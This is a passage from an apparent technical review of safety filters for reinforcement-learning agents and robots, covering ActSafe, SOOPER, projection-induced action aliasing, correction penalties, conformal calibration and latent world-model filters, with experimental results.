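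For tasks with camera images, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with several neural networks and used the spread of their predictions as the measure of uncertainty. The filter adds a multiple of this spread to the predicted cost. They tuned the multiple by experiment, so the proof no longer applies.

A network with random starting weights also cannot predict which actions are dangerous. The agent therefore had 200,000 warm-up steps, 4 per cent of its training, in which violations did not count. After that, each episode of 1,000 steps had a cost budget of 25, so a policy could incur a cost of 1 on 25 of those steps and still meet the limit.

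In these tasks, a simulated robot moved to a goal, pressed a button or pushed a box among hazards. ActSafe had much lower safety costs than the earlier methods. Its reward was slightly lower than that of LAMBDA, a similar method that does not explore to enlarge the safe set. This difference may also be due to ActSafe's caution, according to As and colleagues.

Refusing actions sped up learning in a harder cart-and-pole task, where the agent earned a reward only when the pole was upright and the cart was near the centre. ActSafe learned the task after a million steps of exploration, while OPAX needed 1.25 million because it also explored unsafe areas far from the reward. A filter's false positives can save time if the agent would have learned little about its task from the refused actions.

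As and colleagues also trained the agent in one simulator and moved it to another with different motors and floor friction. Without the pessimism and a cautious training algorithm, the agent sometimes exceeded its cost limit after the move. Pessimism sometimes reduced the reward, and a simulator closer to reality would require less pessimism.

### Using less pessimism

*Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* draws a fixed number of plausible environments at random, instead of searching for the worst one, and requires a policy to meet a slightly tightened cost limit in all of them. The proof requires enough draws for at least one to be very close to the real environment, and this number grows exponentially. It is already more than 24,000 with two state components, a norm limit of 3 and a 5 per cent allowed failure rate, before allowing for how close the match must be.

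In experiments with 30 draws, the agent stayed within its limits on the same two swing-up tasks as ActSafe and needed less tightening. It also learned the pendulum task faster because it had no separate stage that ignored reward. Instead, it chose the policy with the highest predicted reward among those that would provide enough new information. These results suggest that the worst-case calculations rule out many policies needlessly, but the proof does not guarantee the agent's safety with only 30 draws.

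### When the safe region is disconnected

Suppose actions from 0 to 2 and from 3 to 5 are safe, those in between are unsafe, and the best action is 4. Starting from 0, SafeOpt will always refuse 4, because it would have to test unsafe actions to get there. Sui and colleagues therefore guarantee only that SafeOpt finds the best action it can reach through safe ones, and ActSafe's guarantee has the same restriction.

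An error band can also split a connected safe region. Suppose safety falls to 0.05 at x = 2 and then rises again. Every action is safe, but a filter with a ±0.1 band cannot get past the dip, so it refuses every action beyond that point. With a ±0.02 band, it could get past. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* notes the same effect for policies, where a smaller safety margin can join regions that a larger one separates.

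A starting action on the far side would also solve the problem. *Collaborative Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2026), which tunes antenna settings, takes its starting set from earlier, similar tuning problems. This can give the search a better starting point, but the search still reaches only the settings connected to that set.

### When no safe starting policy is known

SafeOpt and the original ActSafe rule accept nothing if the starting set is empty, because every new acceptance depends on an earlier one. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* (2026) constructs the error band differently but also requires a safe starting set. Researchers can look for a starting policy in a simulator or in recorded data, but then safety depends on how well the simulator or data match the real machine.

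Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*, make fuller use of such a policy. Their method, SOOPER, keeps a cautious policy as a fallback throughout learning. It lets the agent take a proposed action if:

cost so far + worst-case estimate of later cost < budget

The estimate assumes that the agent takes the proposed action and then follows the fallback policy. It includes a penalty for the model's uncertainty. Suppose the budget is 10 and the agent has already incurred a cost of 4. If the model predicts a further cost of 2 and the uncertainty penalty is 5, the total is 11. This exceeds the budget, so the agent uses the fallback policy instead. If more data reduce the penalty to 1, the total falls to 7 and the agent can take the proposed action.

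The agent trains in its learned model, where a run ends when the filter would refuse an action. The agent then receives a cautious estimate of the reward that the fallback policy would have earned from that state. It therefore learns to avoid refusals when it can earn more without the fallback. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages it to collect data that will reduce later refusals.

SOOPER is proven to find nearly the best of all safe policies, even if that policy is not connected to the starting policy. But the proof requires a fallback policy whose expected cost from every state is no higher than that of the best policy. A cautious policy trained only on ordinary driving, for example, might not meet this condition during a skid.

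In five simulated tasks, SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout learning, even though Wendl and colleagues had trained its fallback policy under altered physics. They then tested it on a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, using a fallback policy from a physics simulator. In five repetitions, the car stayed within its limit on average and ended with about twice the fallback policy's reward. In another simulated task, they trained the fallback policy on earlier recorded data instead of in a simulator, but this required a large dataset of 2 million steps.

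## Training an agent inside a safety filter

A filter used during training affects what the agent learns as well as what it does. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, by Oh, Nguyen, Hu and Fisac (2025), proves that with a perfect filter an agent can still learn a policy as good as the best safe one. If a filtered agent learns a worse policy, the cause must be an imperfect filter or some difficulty in learning through it. Researchers commonly assume that filtering during training lowers the agent's final performance, and several agents in the earlier tests did earn less with a filter than without one.

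### The perfect-filter theorem

The theorem depends on an exact definition of a safe action. A set of states is controlled-invariant if, from every state in the set, the agent can take an action that is certain to keep it there. If the set also contains no failures, the agent can stay safe in it forever. The union of two such sets has the same property, so there is a largest one. For the braking car described earlier, the largest set contains every state with distance d and speed at most √(2d).

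No policy can guarantee safety from a state outside this largest set. If one could, every state the agent might reach under that policy would also be safe under it. Adding those states to the largest set would produce a larger safe set, which is a contradiction.

An action is safe if every state that could follow it lies in the largest set. The perfect filter must leave every safe action unchanged, but the theorem holds whichever safe action the filter substitutes for an unsafe one.

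Oh and colleagues then treat the filter as part of the environment. When the agent proposes action a in state s, the environment carries out the filter's output, φ(s, a), and returns the reward and next state that follow from it. Let V(s) be the highest expected discounted reward the agent can earn from state s in this filtered environment:

V(s) = maximum over all proposals a of [reward for φ(s, a) + γ × expected V(next state)]

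As a ranges over all possible actions, φ(s, a) ranges over exactly the safe ones. The filter never outputs an unsafe action, and the agent can obtain any safe action by proposing it. We can therefore write the same equation without the filter:

V(s) = maximum over all safe actions a of [reward for a + γ × expected V(next state)]

The best return of any policy that never risks a failure also satisfies this equation. The equation has only one solution if rewards are bounded and the discount γ is below 1, so the best return with the filter equals the best return of any such policy.

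The theorem also covers training. The agent stays safe at every step, whatever its policy. Any learning algorithm guaranteed to converge in ordinary environments of this kind also converges in the filtered one. As long as the filter stays on after training, a return within ε of the best filtered return is also within ε of the best safe return.

These results hold only if training starts inside the largest safe set and neither the environment nor the filter changes over time. Safety critics and filters with confidence bounds change as data is collected, so the theorem applies to them only once they stop changing. The filter must also be perfect, and Zhang and colleagues note that the equivalence holds for a learned filter like FAITH only up to its learning errors. The theorem also doesn't cover how long learning will take.

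### The Goal and Circle experiments

Oh and colleagues tested two filters on a simulated car controlled by continuous torques on its two driven wheels. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without hitting any of four pillars or crossing a square wall. In the Circle task, it earned the most reward by driving fast along a circle inside a square wall. Any violation ended the episode.

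Both filters used the same fallback policy, which the researchers had trained in advance to keep the car safe. They differed in how they checked a proposed action:

- The value-based filter used a neural network's estimate of whether the car would remain safe.
- The rollout-based filter simulated the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of the fallback policy. It passed the action only if the car slowed almost to a stop without a violation.

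A stopped car stays safe in these tasks, so the second check guarantees safety as long as the simulation is accurate. The first check relies on the network, so it can be wrong when the network is wrong.

The rollout-based filter had no violations in either task across five random seeds. The value-based filter had some, but fewer than both an unfiltered agent and CPO, a standard method that limits the expected cost of violations. In Goal, both filtered agents matched the final return of the unfiltered one. In Circle, the agent with the rollout-based filter learned much faster than the others and ended with a significantly higher return.

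The agent probably learned faster with the filter because an unfiltered car often hits the wall when driving fast near the circle. The filter prevents these crashes, so the agent spends more of its time on useful driving. In Goal, the shortest route is often free of obstacles, so the filter had fewer crashes to prevent and saved less time.

The violation counts exclude the two million simulated steps used to train the fallback policy, far more than the 100,000 steps of task training in Goal or the 150,000 in Circle. However, a designer can reuse the fallback policy for other tasks with the same car and hazards.

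The rollout-based filter is imperfect too, because it blocks an action if this particular fallback policy cannot stop the car in time, even if a better one could. The researchers did not measure how many safe actions it blocked, and the best safe return in these tasks is unknown. The results show that blocking these actions did not put the filtered agents behind the other methods, but it may still have lowered their returns.

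### The cost of protecting too small a set

Suppose a filter protects a controlled-invariant set that is smaller than the largest one, perhaps because its designer added a margin. Within the smaller set, the filter passes every action that is certain to keep the agent there and replaces all others. The same proof applies to the smaller set, so the agent is still safe and learning can still converge, but only to the best return among policies that never leave that set.

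For example, suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 when it reaches a goal, and the discount is 0.95 per step. The shortest route takes 10 steps through a narrow gap, for a return of 0.95¹⁰, or about 0.60. If the filter closes the gap and the robot must take a 25-step detour, the best possible return falls to 0.95²⁵, or about 0.28. If the filter closes the detour too, the return is 0. More training cannot recover this loss, because these returns already assume the best policy the filter allows.

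How much return the agent loses by taking a detour depends on the discount factor. At 0.99 per step, the two routes are worth 0.90 and 0.78, so forcing the agent to detour by closing the gap reduces its return by 14 per cent instead of 54 per cent. Closing both routes still reduces its return to zero.

The location of the lost states therefore matters more than their number. In the Ball task, the margin removed about half of the cube without blocking any target. A filter that removed only a few centimetres at a doorway could make a whole room unreachable. Judging the two by the share of safe actions refused would make the Ball margin look more harmful than the doorway filter.

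A filter that alters many safe actions may leave the best return unchanged. If a filter reduced every thrust by a tenth, it would change nearly all safe actions, but the agent could learn to propose more thrust and would lose only the top tenth of the range. The best return falls only if the agent can't get an action it needs, whatever it proposes. If the filter misses some unsafe actions, the best return can rise, because the agent can take those actions too. The agent will tend to learn an unsafe action if it earns more reward, as the Road Runner agent did.

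Adding the filter only after training does not avoid the problem. Walter, Markgraf and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Analytic Gradients in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain that a policy trained without a filter may rely on unsafe actions and never learn the safe alternatives. In the example above, a robot that had learned only the 10-step route might stop at the closed gap and earn no reward, even though the 25-step detour was available.

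### How many proposals become one action

The theorem describes the best policy, but the agent still has to find it. Projection can make this difficult because it maps many proposed actions to the same executed action. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) calls this action aliasing.

Suppose actions range from −1 to 1 and only those up to 0.5 are safe. The filter changes 0.6, 0.8 and 1 to 0.5, so all three lead to the same next state and the same reward. When actions have two components, the filter changes all unsafe actions on a line perpendicular to the boundary to the same safe action. At a corner of the safe set, it changes a wedge of unsafe actions to the corner point.

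This matters because most agents that learn continuous actions train a critic alongside the policy. This critic estimates the later reward from each action, whereas the safety critics described earlier estimate risk. The learning algorithm then changes the policy in the direction that increases the critic's estimate.

Let the reward for an executed action a be −(a − 0.2)², with no later consequences. The best action is 0.2, which is safe. Without a filter, the slope of the reward at 0.8 is −1.2, so the algorithm would lower the action. With the filter, the agent executes 0.5 for every proposal above 0.5 and earns −0.09, so the slope at 0.8 is zero. The algorithm therefore doesn't lower the proposal, and the agent keeps executing 0.5. Random exploration may still move the proposal below 0.5, but only if the variations are large enough.

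The filter in this example makes no errors. It blocks only unsafe actions, and the best action is always available, yet the agent fails to learn it. Aliasing can therefore reduce performance even without false positives, and blocking safe actions as well makes the flat region larger.

### Placing the filter in the environment or in the policy

If the designer places the filter in the environment, as Oh and colleagues do, the critic learns the value of the proposed action. If the filter is instead the last layer of the policy, the critic learns the value of the executed action, and the learning algorithm calculates how a change in the proposed action would change the executed one.

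Making the filter part of the policy avoids the flat critic but not the aliasing. In the example, the critic's slope at the executed action of 0.5 is −0.6, which correctly points towards 0.2. The algorithm multiplies this slope by the rate at which the executed action changes with the proposal. For proposals above 0.5 that rate is zero, so the policy receives no gradient. If the action has several components, the rate is zero only in the direction perpendicular to the boundary, and the policy can still learn along it.

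Markgraf and colleagues prove that both arrangements have the same best return. Some algorithms also learn identically under both, because their critic estimates only the value of states and their policy draws actions at random. For algorithms whose policy always chooses the same action in a given state, the results can differ.

The researchers expected aliasing to do more harm when the projection is inside the policy, because the projection itself then makes the gradient exactly zero. When the projection is in the environment, the gradient comes from a learned critic, whose errors may leave some slope where the true values are flat. That slope can help the agent leave a region where it would be stuck with a perfect critic.

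### Penalising corrections

The usual remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever the filter changes an action:

penalty = w × (distance between the proposed and executed actions)²

With w = 1, a proposal of 0.8 in the example earns −0.09 − 0.3² = −0.18. The slope there is now −0.6, so the algorithm lowers the proposal towards 0.5. Once the proposal is safe, the algorithm follows the slope of the ordinary reward to 0.2.

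In theory, this penalty doesn't change the best return, because the best safe policy can propose safe actions directly and never incur it. However, a policy that varies its actions at random will sometimes incur the penalty near the boundary and may learn to stay farther away. This lowers its return if the best route runs close to an obstacle.

Markgraf and colleagues compared two other remedies for a filter inside the policy. The first adds the squared distance directly to the policy's training loss. This moves unsafe proposals only as far as the boundary of the safe set and does not account for later corrections. The second, which they proposed, trains a second critic to predict the total penalty over the rest of the episode. This critic can move the policy well inside the safe set if that avoids later corrections.

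The experiments used four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, holding a quadrotor in position, steering a small robot called the seeker past obstacles, and managing a building's battery and heat pump. Each test used seven training runs. The table gives average returns for TD3, an algorithm that learns a policy with one definite action per state. Values closer to zero are better. The columns with a remedy show the best result over four penalty weights and, when the filter is inside the policy, over both remedies as well.

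| Task | Filter in environment | In environment, with penalty | Filter in policy | In policy, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −44.3 |
| Seeker | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 |
| Building energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, placing the filter in the policy gave much worse results in three of the four tasks, partly because several runs failed to converge. The remedies fixed most of this, and the improved versions matched or beat the environment filter with a penalty, but they took 3 to 12 times as much computing time. Returns varied widely between tests, especially in the seeker task. Choosing the best weight after seeing the results also makes the remedies look somewhat better than they would be in practice.

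The penalty did not always help when the filter was in the environment. With TD3, every penalty weight lowered the average return for both the pendulum and the building. The unpenalised pendulum agent hardly ever triggered the filter, so the penalty had little to correct. In the building, a weight of 1 reduced corrections from 17 per episode to none but lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1, so an agent that never triggers its filter can have a worse policy than one that often does.

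With A2C, an algorithm that uses a stochastic policy, the best penalty weight raised the pendulum return from −177 to −25, but a weight of 2 raised it only to −156. In the seeker task, every weight made A2C worse, and the heaviest penalty lowered the return from −19 to −56. Markgraf and colleagues attribute the penalty's poor results in this task to two factors: progress and safety are hard to balance, and the agent already performed well without a penalty.

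Another remedy is to learn from the executed actions. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) points out that a critic can overvalue unsafe proposals because the filter corrects them before they take effect. Its method trains the policy to imitate the safe actions that the agents carried out, with more weight on those that led to better results. The method does not search for the proposal with the highest estimated value, so errors in the estimates for unexecuted proposals cannot affect the policy.

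### When learning stopped completely

Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, found a case in which a flat critic stopped all learning. Their agent had to balance a pole on a moving cart while a filter in the environment used a learned model to keep the cart and pole within limits. They ran two versions of the task with five seeds each.

Four of the ten runs never learned. Their returns were between 8 and 32, compared with about 136 for the others. In one of these four, the filter mapped 55 per cent of the action range to a single action, and the critic's estimates varied by less than 0.001 over the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a run that learned.

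The critic's estimates were flat even for the 45 per cent of actions outside the collapsed region. Kushwaha and Biron explain that if much of the action range collapses early in training, the critic can learn that the action makes no difference, which leaves the policy no slope to follow. This complicates the argument that an imperfect critic is less vulnerable to aliasing, because here the critic's error extended the flat region instead of leaving a useful slope.

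A correction penalty with a weight of 0.3 fixed all four stalled runs. Their returns rose to between 134 and 137 with no violations, and the penalty did not harm the healthy runs. A weight of 1 was less reliable, and one run recovered only partially. The researchers took the penalty from earlier work on drones, where it was meant to stop the agent from relying on the filter.

They also trained the critic on executed actions while keeping the penalty. One run in ten still stalled, with a return of 31 and a violation in 92 per cent of its episodes. The algorithm still searched for the proposal with the highest estimated value, although the critic had never trained on the proposals that the filter changed. The imitation method in *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* avoids that search.

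Kushwaha and Biron do not report how many actions in the collapsed 55 per cent were safe, so it is unclear how much false positives contributed to the stalls. If many were safe, a more permissive filter would have left more of the range distinguishable and might have prevented some stalls without a penalty.

### Replacement, projection and masking compared

Projection, replacement and masking affect exploration differently. In the earlier example, actions range from −1 to 1, and those up to 0.5 are safe. If an untrained policy samples actions uniformly from this range, a quarter of them are unsafe.

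- With projection, the agent carries out exactly 0.5 a quarter of the time, so it has too many examples from the boundary and too few from the interior.
- Replacement with a random safe action spreads the same quarter evenly over the safe range.
- Replacement with a fallback policy turns all of them into one cautious action.
- Masking rescales the whole action range to fit the set of allowed actions, so different proposals always lead to different actions.

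Replacement also causes aliasing, since every refused proposal leads to the same fallback action or to a random action drawn in the same way. Random replacement lets the agent try actions throughout the safe range, which can reveal better ones, but it makes behaviour more erratic while the agent still proposes many unsafe actions.

Masking avoids aliasing but may reduce the best possible return. In the example, the centred box that Krasowski and colleagues use for masking allows only actions from −0.5 to 0.5, which excludes a third of the safe actions. If the best action is −0.8, the agent can never take it. Projection would still allow −0.8, though the agent might take longer to find it. Ray masking, a later method that Walter and colleagues adapt, does not need such a box because it can rescale actions to fit more general shapes.

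In an early benchmark, Krasowski and colleagues compared the three approaches on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor. They used the same set of safe states for each approach and ran five learning algorithms with ten seeds each. All three prevented every safety violation, while the unfiltered agents still had some violations after converging.

On the quadrotor, replacement with random safe actions had the highest return on average and needed the fewest interventions. Penalizing interventions improved both replacement and projection, and raised their returns above the average of the unfiltered agents. Training on executed actions helped projection but made replacement worse.

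The ranking may not carry over to other tasks. Both tasks involve holding a machine near a point well inside the safe set, where a random safe action is less likely to do lasting harm. A robot in a narrow passage could go off course after a few random actions. Krasowski and colleagues cite a study of power systems in which a fallback policy worked better than random replacement. The average also covers more than continuous control, because two of the five algorithms used discrete actions.

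The benchmark did not include the newer remedies for projection, which made a large difference in tests by Markgraf and colleagues. On their quadrotor task with projection inside the policy, adding the penalty critic raised the return from −66.3 to −44.3 without changing which actions were safe.

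## Safety filters that judge camera images: how many safe actions they refuse

Most of the filters described so far use exact quantities such as positions and speeds. Many robots have to rely on a camera for some of what they need to know, and nobody can write a formula for detecting from pixels that an open bag is about to spill. Researchers have therefore built filters that use a learned model to evaluate images. How often these filters block safe actions depends partly on how much of the image the model keeps.

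### A filter that prevents spills from an open bag

A world model is a learned model that predicts what will happen after each of a robot's actions. Predicting every pixel is difficult and mostly unnecessary, so a network called an encoder first compresses the images into a list of numbers, the latent. In one experiment described below, the encoder compresses two small colour images from 24,576 numbers to 192. A second network, the transition model, predicts the next latent from the current latent and the action. A latent safety filter judges actions from these latents, without access to the true state of the world.

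Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, built such a filter for a robot arm that handles an open bag of Skittles. They recorded 1,000 runs of random movements, 150 clean lifts and 150 lifts that spilled sweets. They trained a world model on these 1,300 runs, labelled the images that showed a spill by hand, and trained a classifier whose output is negative when a latent shows a spill. They then trained a value function V inside the world model, using the same rule as the critic in *FAITH* but with the signs reversed. V is the lowest output the classifier will give if the robot acts as safely as it can. If V is negative, the model predicts a spill whatever the robot does.

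In operation, the filter predicts the latent that would follow the proposed action. If V at that latent is above 0.3, the filter allows the action. Otherwise, it hands control to a policy trained to keep V high. A threshold of 0 would be enough in theory, and the extra 0.3 is a margin for errors and delays.

The researchers first tested the filter on a bad policy, which had learned to lift the bag by its closed end. This policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs without the filter and in 4 of 15 with it, and three of those four spills were a single sweet. A good policy, which grips the bag in the middle, spilled one sweet in 15 runs both with and without the filter, so the filter did not hinder it. The researchers did not count how many safe actions the filter refused, and a filter has few chances to refuse safe actions by mistake when the policy stays far from danger.

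The researchers could measure both kinds of error in a simpler task, in which a simulated car avoids a round obstacle and a computer can calculate exactly which states are unsafe. The filter, which used images and the car's heading, classified 2.7 per cent of safe states as unsafe and 1.4 per cent of unsafe states as safe. When the researchers removed all right turns from the training data, the world model could not predict escapes to the right, so the filter also rejected states from which the car could escape only by turning right.

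In a third task, a simulated arm had to lift a block from between two others without toppling them. Nakamura and colleagues compared their filter with a safety critic that used the same world model. Lowering the critic's risk threshold from 0.1 to 0.05 reduced the share of runs with a toppled block from 28 to 22 per cent, but the share in which the arm never lifted its block rose from 4 to 70 per cent. With their own filter, no run was left unfinished and blocks toppled in 20 per cent.

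The bag filter also worked with Skittles bags of other colours, but it failed to prevent spills from bags of M&M's, which are stiffer. Errors in the world model, the classifier or the value function can cause the filter to miss unsafe actions, and the researchers give no guaranteed limit on how often this happens.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal calibration guarantees a limit on the miss rate even if the networks are inaccurate. The designer keeps n unsafe actions out of training, and the finished filter gives each one a risk score. To allow a miss rate of δ, the designer calculates k = δ(n + 1), rounded down, and sets the threshold at the k-th smallest score. The filter refuses every action that scores at or above the threshold.

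Mootz and colleagues calibrated their maze filters with 598 unsafe actions, one from each of 598 recorded episodes. With a miss rate of 2 per cent allowed, 0.02 × 599 is 11.98, which rounds down to 11, so the threshold is the 11th smallest score. If the agent proposes a new unsafe action from the same source, then before anyone looks at the scores, the new action is equally likely to take any of the 599 places in the ranking. The filter misses it only if its score is below the threshold, which requires one of the lowest 11 places. The probability of this is at most 11/599, or 1.8 per cent.

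This figure is an average over all possible calibration sets. With a single set of 598, the true miss rate would usually lie between about 1 and 3 per cent. The argument also assumes that the new action resembles the calibration actions, so it can fail when a new policy proposes different ones. The filter in *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) becomes more cautious during operation when the world model's predictions turn out wrong.

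The calculation uses no safe actions, so the guarantee does not limit false positives. If the filter's scores were random numbers, the 11th smallest of 598 would still be a valid threshold, and the filter would still miss only about 2 per cent of unsafe actions. But it would also refuse about 98 per cent of safe ones.

The guarantee also applies only to the score that the designer calibrated. In *AnySafe*, Agrawal, Seo and colleagues (2025) let a user show the filter an image of an outcome to avoid, such as sweets swept into the wrong corner of a table. They calibrated how similar a scene must be to this image to count as a failure. Lowering the allowed miss rate from 10 to 1 per cent made the filter intervene earlier and keep the objects farther from the forbidden area.

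In a simulated car task, they set a threshold that allowed only 0.5 per cent of failures to go unrecognised. They then applied it to an uncalibrated value function that predicts later failures, and the function classified 8 per cent of unsafe states as safe. That share rose to 48 per cent when they compared the world model's latents directly, without an extra network trained to recognise similar positions. The raw latents contained information about the scene but did not arrange it to separate safe states from unsafe ones.

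### Dangers that the camera cannot see

*How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested safety filters on a robot arm that tipped an opaque bottle over a plate. The bottle looked the same whether it was full or empty. The filter had to prevent a spill if the bottle contained rice, but tipping an empty bottle was harmless. One filter used only a camera, and another also used a touch sensor on the gripper.

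The researchers calibrated both filters on 50 pours that had spilled rice, allowing each filter to miss 12 per cent of spills. Since 0.12 × 51 is 6.12, each filter's threshold was the sixth-lowest spill probability its model predicted for those pours. The threshold was 0.24 with touch but only 0.02 with the camera alone, because the camera model had often rated real spills as very unlikely. The camera filter therefore refused any pour with a predicted spill probability of 0.02 or more.

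| 50 pours with each bottle | Camera only | Camera and touch |
|---|---|---|
| Full bottle: spills the filter let through | 14% | 14% |
| Empty bottle: harmless pours the filter refused | 82% | 40% |

Calibration gave the two filters the same miss rate, close to the 12 per cent allowed. The filter without touch had to refuse twice as many harmless pours as the other to reach that rate.

In a second task, the arm held a pan of wax over a hotplate and had to lift it before the wax passed 72°C. A colour camera shows wax melting but not how hot it is. The filter with only this camera failed to lift the pan in 17 of 20 trials, while one that also had an infrared camera lifted it every time. Kim and colleagues also trained a world model that received only colour images but had to predict the infrared ones. The filter built on this model also lifted the pan in all 20 trials, so the infrared camera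 was needed only for training.

This filter still could not determine the temperature from the colour image, so it intervened early. On average, it intervened when the wax's brightness in the infrared image, which rises with temperature, was 0.52. The filter with infrared input intervened at 0.70 on average, and the limit was 0.75. Training had taught the colour-image filter that lifting the pan reduces the danger, but not when lifting becomes necessary.

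A filter can also learn to avoid images that show a failure rather than the failure. In a simulated version of the task, a vehicle had to leave a hot area before it overheated, but its burns became visible to the colour camera only after it had left. The colour-camera filter kept the vehicle in the hot area, where the camera would not show any burns.

### Two scenes with one latent

The encoder can also discard information that the images contain. A latent filter uses only the latent and the proposed action, so if two scenes have the same latent, it gives the same verdict on an action in both. If the action is safe in one scene and unsafe in the other, one verdict is wrong. A filter calibrated to miss very few unsafe actions will usually refuse the action in both scenes, so the safe one becomes a false positive. A better classifier or monitor can't prevent this if it also uses only the latent.

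*Latent Safety Filters* (Mootz, Nili Ahmadabadi and Akhavian, 2026) analyses the problem with a state of two numbers, x and y. The encoder keeps only x. Suppose the state is safe as long as x + y is at most 1. If y always stays between −0.3 and 0.3, the filter can guarantee safety by keeping x at or below 0.7. This margin is necessary when y is 0.3, but when y is −0.3, any x up to 1.3 would be safe. If y can grow without bound, no limit on x guarantees safety. The world model can still predict x perfectly, so checking its predictions would not reveal the danger.

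Calculating such a margin requires the true state and a numerical measure of safety. Data recorded from a robot usually show only whether each action turned out safe. Mootz and colleagues therefore propose a measure called the overlap, which needs only these safe-or-unsafe labels.

Counting exact matches would not work, because a network gives almost every image a slightly different latent. They group similar latents into clusters and similar actions into bins. Each combination of a cluster and a bin is a cell. The overlap is the share of safe actions whose cell also contains at least one unsafe action. Suppose the data fill three cells:

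| Cell | Safe actions | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| B | 30 | 1 |
| C | 20 | 19 |

Cells B and C contain 50 of the 100 safe actions, so the overlap is 0.5.

The overlap is the smallest share of safe actions that a filter can refuse if it gives one verdict per cell and misses nothing in the data. To prove this, let cell j contain aⱼ safe and bⱼ unsafe actions. A filter that misses nothing must refuse every cell in which bⱼ is at least 1, and it then refuses all the safe actions in those cells as well. The share it refuses is therefore at least:

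overlap = (sum of aⱼ over cells with bⱼ ≥ 1) / (sum of aⱼ over all cells)

A filter that refuses exactly these cells and no others reaches this minimum, so no filter of this kind can do better.

A single unsafe action can raise the measure sharply. In the example, one unsafe action in cell B makes the filter refuse 30 safe ones. A filter allowed to miss that one unsafe action out of 20 would refuse only cell C, and its false positive rate would fall from 50 to 20 per cent. The overlap also depends on cell size, since larger cells are more likely to contain both safe and unsafe actions. It is therefore useful for comparing latents divided in the same way, but it doesn't predict the false positive rate of a trained classifier, which can accept some actions in a cell and refuse others.

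### Three filters in a maze

Mootz and colleagues used the overlap to compare three designs in their simulated U-shaped maze. In each episode, a block stands in one of the maze's seven open squares, chosen at random. The encoders receive the ball's position and velocity and two consecutive camera images, and the block appears only in the images. An action consists of five pushes, and it counts as unsafe if the ball touches a wall or the block during the pushes or while braking afterwards.

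The designs differ in how they use the safety labels:

- The plain design trains the world model without labels and then trains a classifier on its latent.
- The joint design adds the prediction of the labels to the world model's own training.
- The separate design leaves the world model alone and trains a second encoder only for safety. Its latent has just 20 numbers.

The data came from 3,000 episodes of 60 random actions each. The researchers divided each latent into 100 clusters and the actions into 9 bins to measure the overlap. They trained the same kind of small classifier on each latent and calibrated it to allow a 2 per cent miss rate. Finally, they ran a planner with each filter in 150 new episodes. The planner always used the plain world model, so only the filter changed.

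| | No filter | Plain | Joint | Separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap | – | 0.96–0.97 | 0.94–0.96 | 0.44–0.46 |
| Safe actions refused | – | 30% | 32% | 16% |
| Unsafe actions missed | – | 1.8% | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Unsafe actions missed, when the block was the cause | – | 15% | 12% | 3% |
| Goals reached | 72% | 39% | 32% | 72% |
| Stopped before the goal without contact | 0% | 61% | 68% | 22% |
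| Episodes ending in contact with a wall | 37% | 1% | 0% | 6% |
| Episodes ending in contact with the block | 11% | 3% | 1% | 1% |

The goal and stop rates are based on the 109 episodes in which the block did not cut the ball off from its goal, while the contact rates are based on all 150 episodes.

The separate encoder had less than half the overlap of the other designs, and its filter refused about half as many safe actions at nearly the same miss rate. Its planner reached as many goals as an unfiltered one, with far fewer contacts. The plain design also prevented nearly all contacts, but largely by stopping the ball. In 109 episodes, none of which ended in a contact, the ball reached its goal 72 per cent of the time without a filter and 39 per cent of the time with the plain design's filter. In at least a third of these episodes, then, the filter stopped a ball that had reached its goal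 without it.

The plain latent failed because it left out the block. The researchers showed this with 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the block's position, which made the same action safe in one scene and unsafe in the other. The two latents in a pair were almost identical. The filter refused the action in both scenes of 484 pairs and allowed it in both scenes of the other 116. The joint design judged 10 per cent of the pairs correctly, and the separate design 86 per cent.

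A world model can learn to predict its next latent well without recording everything in the image. Adding safety labels to its training barely changed what it recorded. The separate encoder was trained only on the labels and the time the ball needs to brake, so its training more strongly favored recording the block. It could do this because the block was visible, whereas no encoder could have recovered the contents of the opaque bottle from an image.

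A filter calibrated to a low average miss rate can still miss many unsafe actions of one kind. The plain filter kept its overall miss rate below 2 per cent, but it missed 15 per cent of the unsafe actions that involved the block. Walls caused most of the other accidents, and the ball's position and velocity are enough to predict those.

The separate design had the most wall contacts of the three filters, in about 9 of the 150 episodes (about 6 per cent). This may be partly because it stopped the ball less often, which left more chances for a collision. But a reference filter with the exact positions of the ball and the block stopped the ball as often as the separate design did, and it had wall contacts in only 3 per cent of episodes and reached 74 per cent of the goals.

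The comparison covers one maze and one world model, and the plain and joint latents each come from a single training run. In the planner test, the separate encoder also used a different classifier, which was trained together with it. This classifier refused 19 per cent of safe recorded actions instead of 16, so the change probably didn't help the planner. The guarantee on misses applies to random actions like those in the data, and a planner's actions are not random.

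The separate design had the lowest overlap regardless of the number of clusters. With 50 clusters, its overlap was 0.52 to 0.54, compared with at least 0.97 for the other designs. With 200 clusters, it was 0.37, compared with at least 0.78. The plain and joint designs were too close to rank reliably, and their filters also performed similarly.

### The price of allowing fewer misses

The researchers repeated the calibration for other miss rates. The table shows the share of safe actions each filter refused. The first row is for a classifier that received only the ball's position and velocity, not camera images.

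| Misses allowed | 20% | 10% | 5% | 2% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No camera | 8% | 20% | 37% | 56% | 69% | 78% | 84% |
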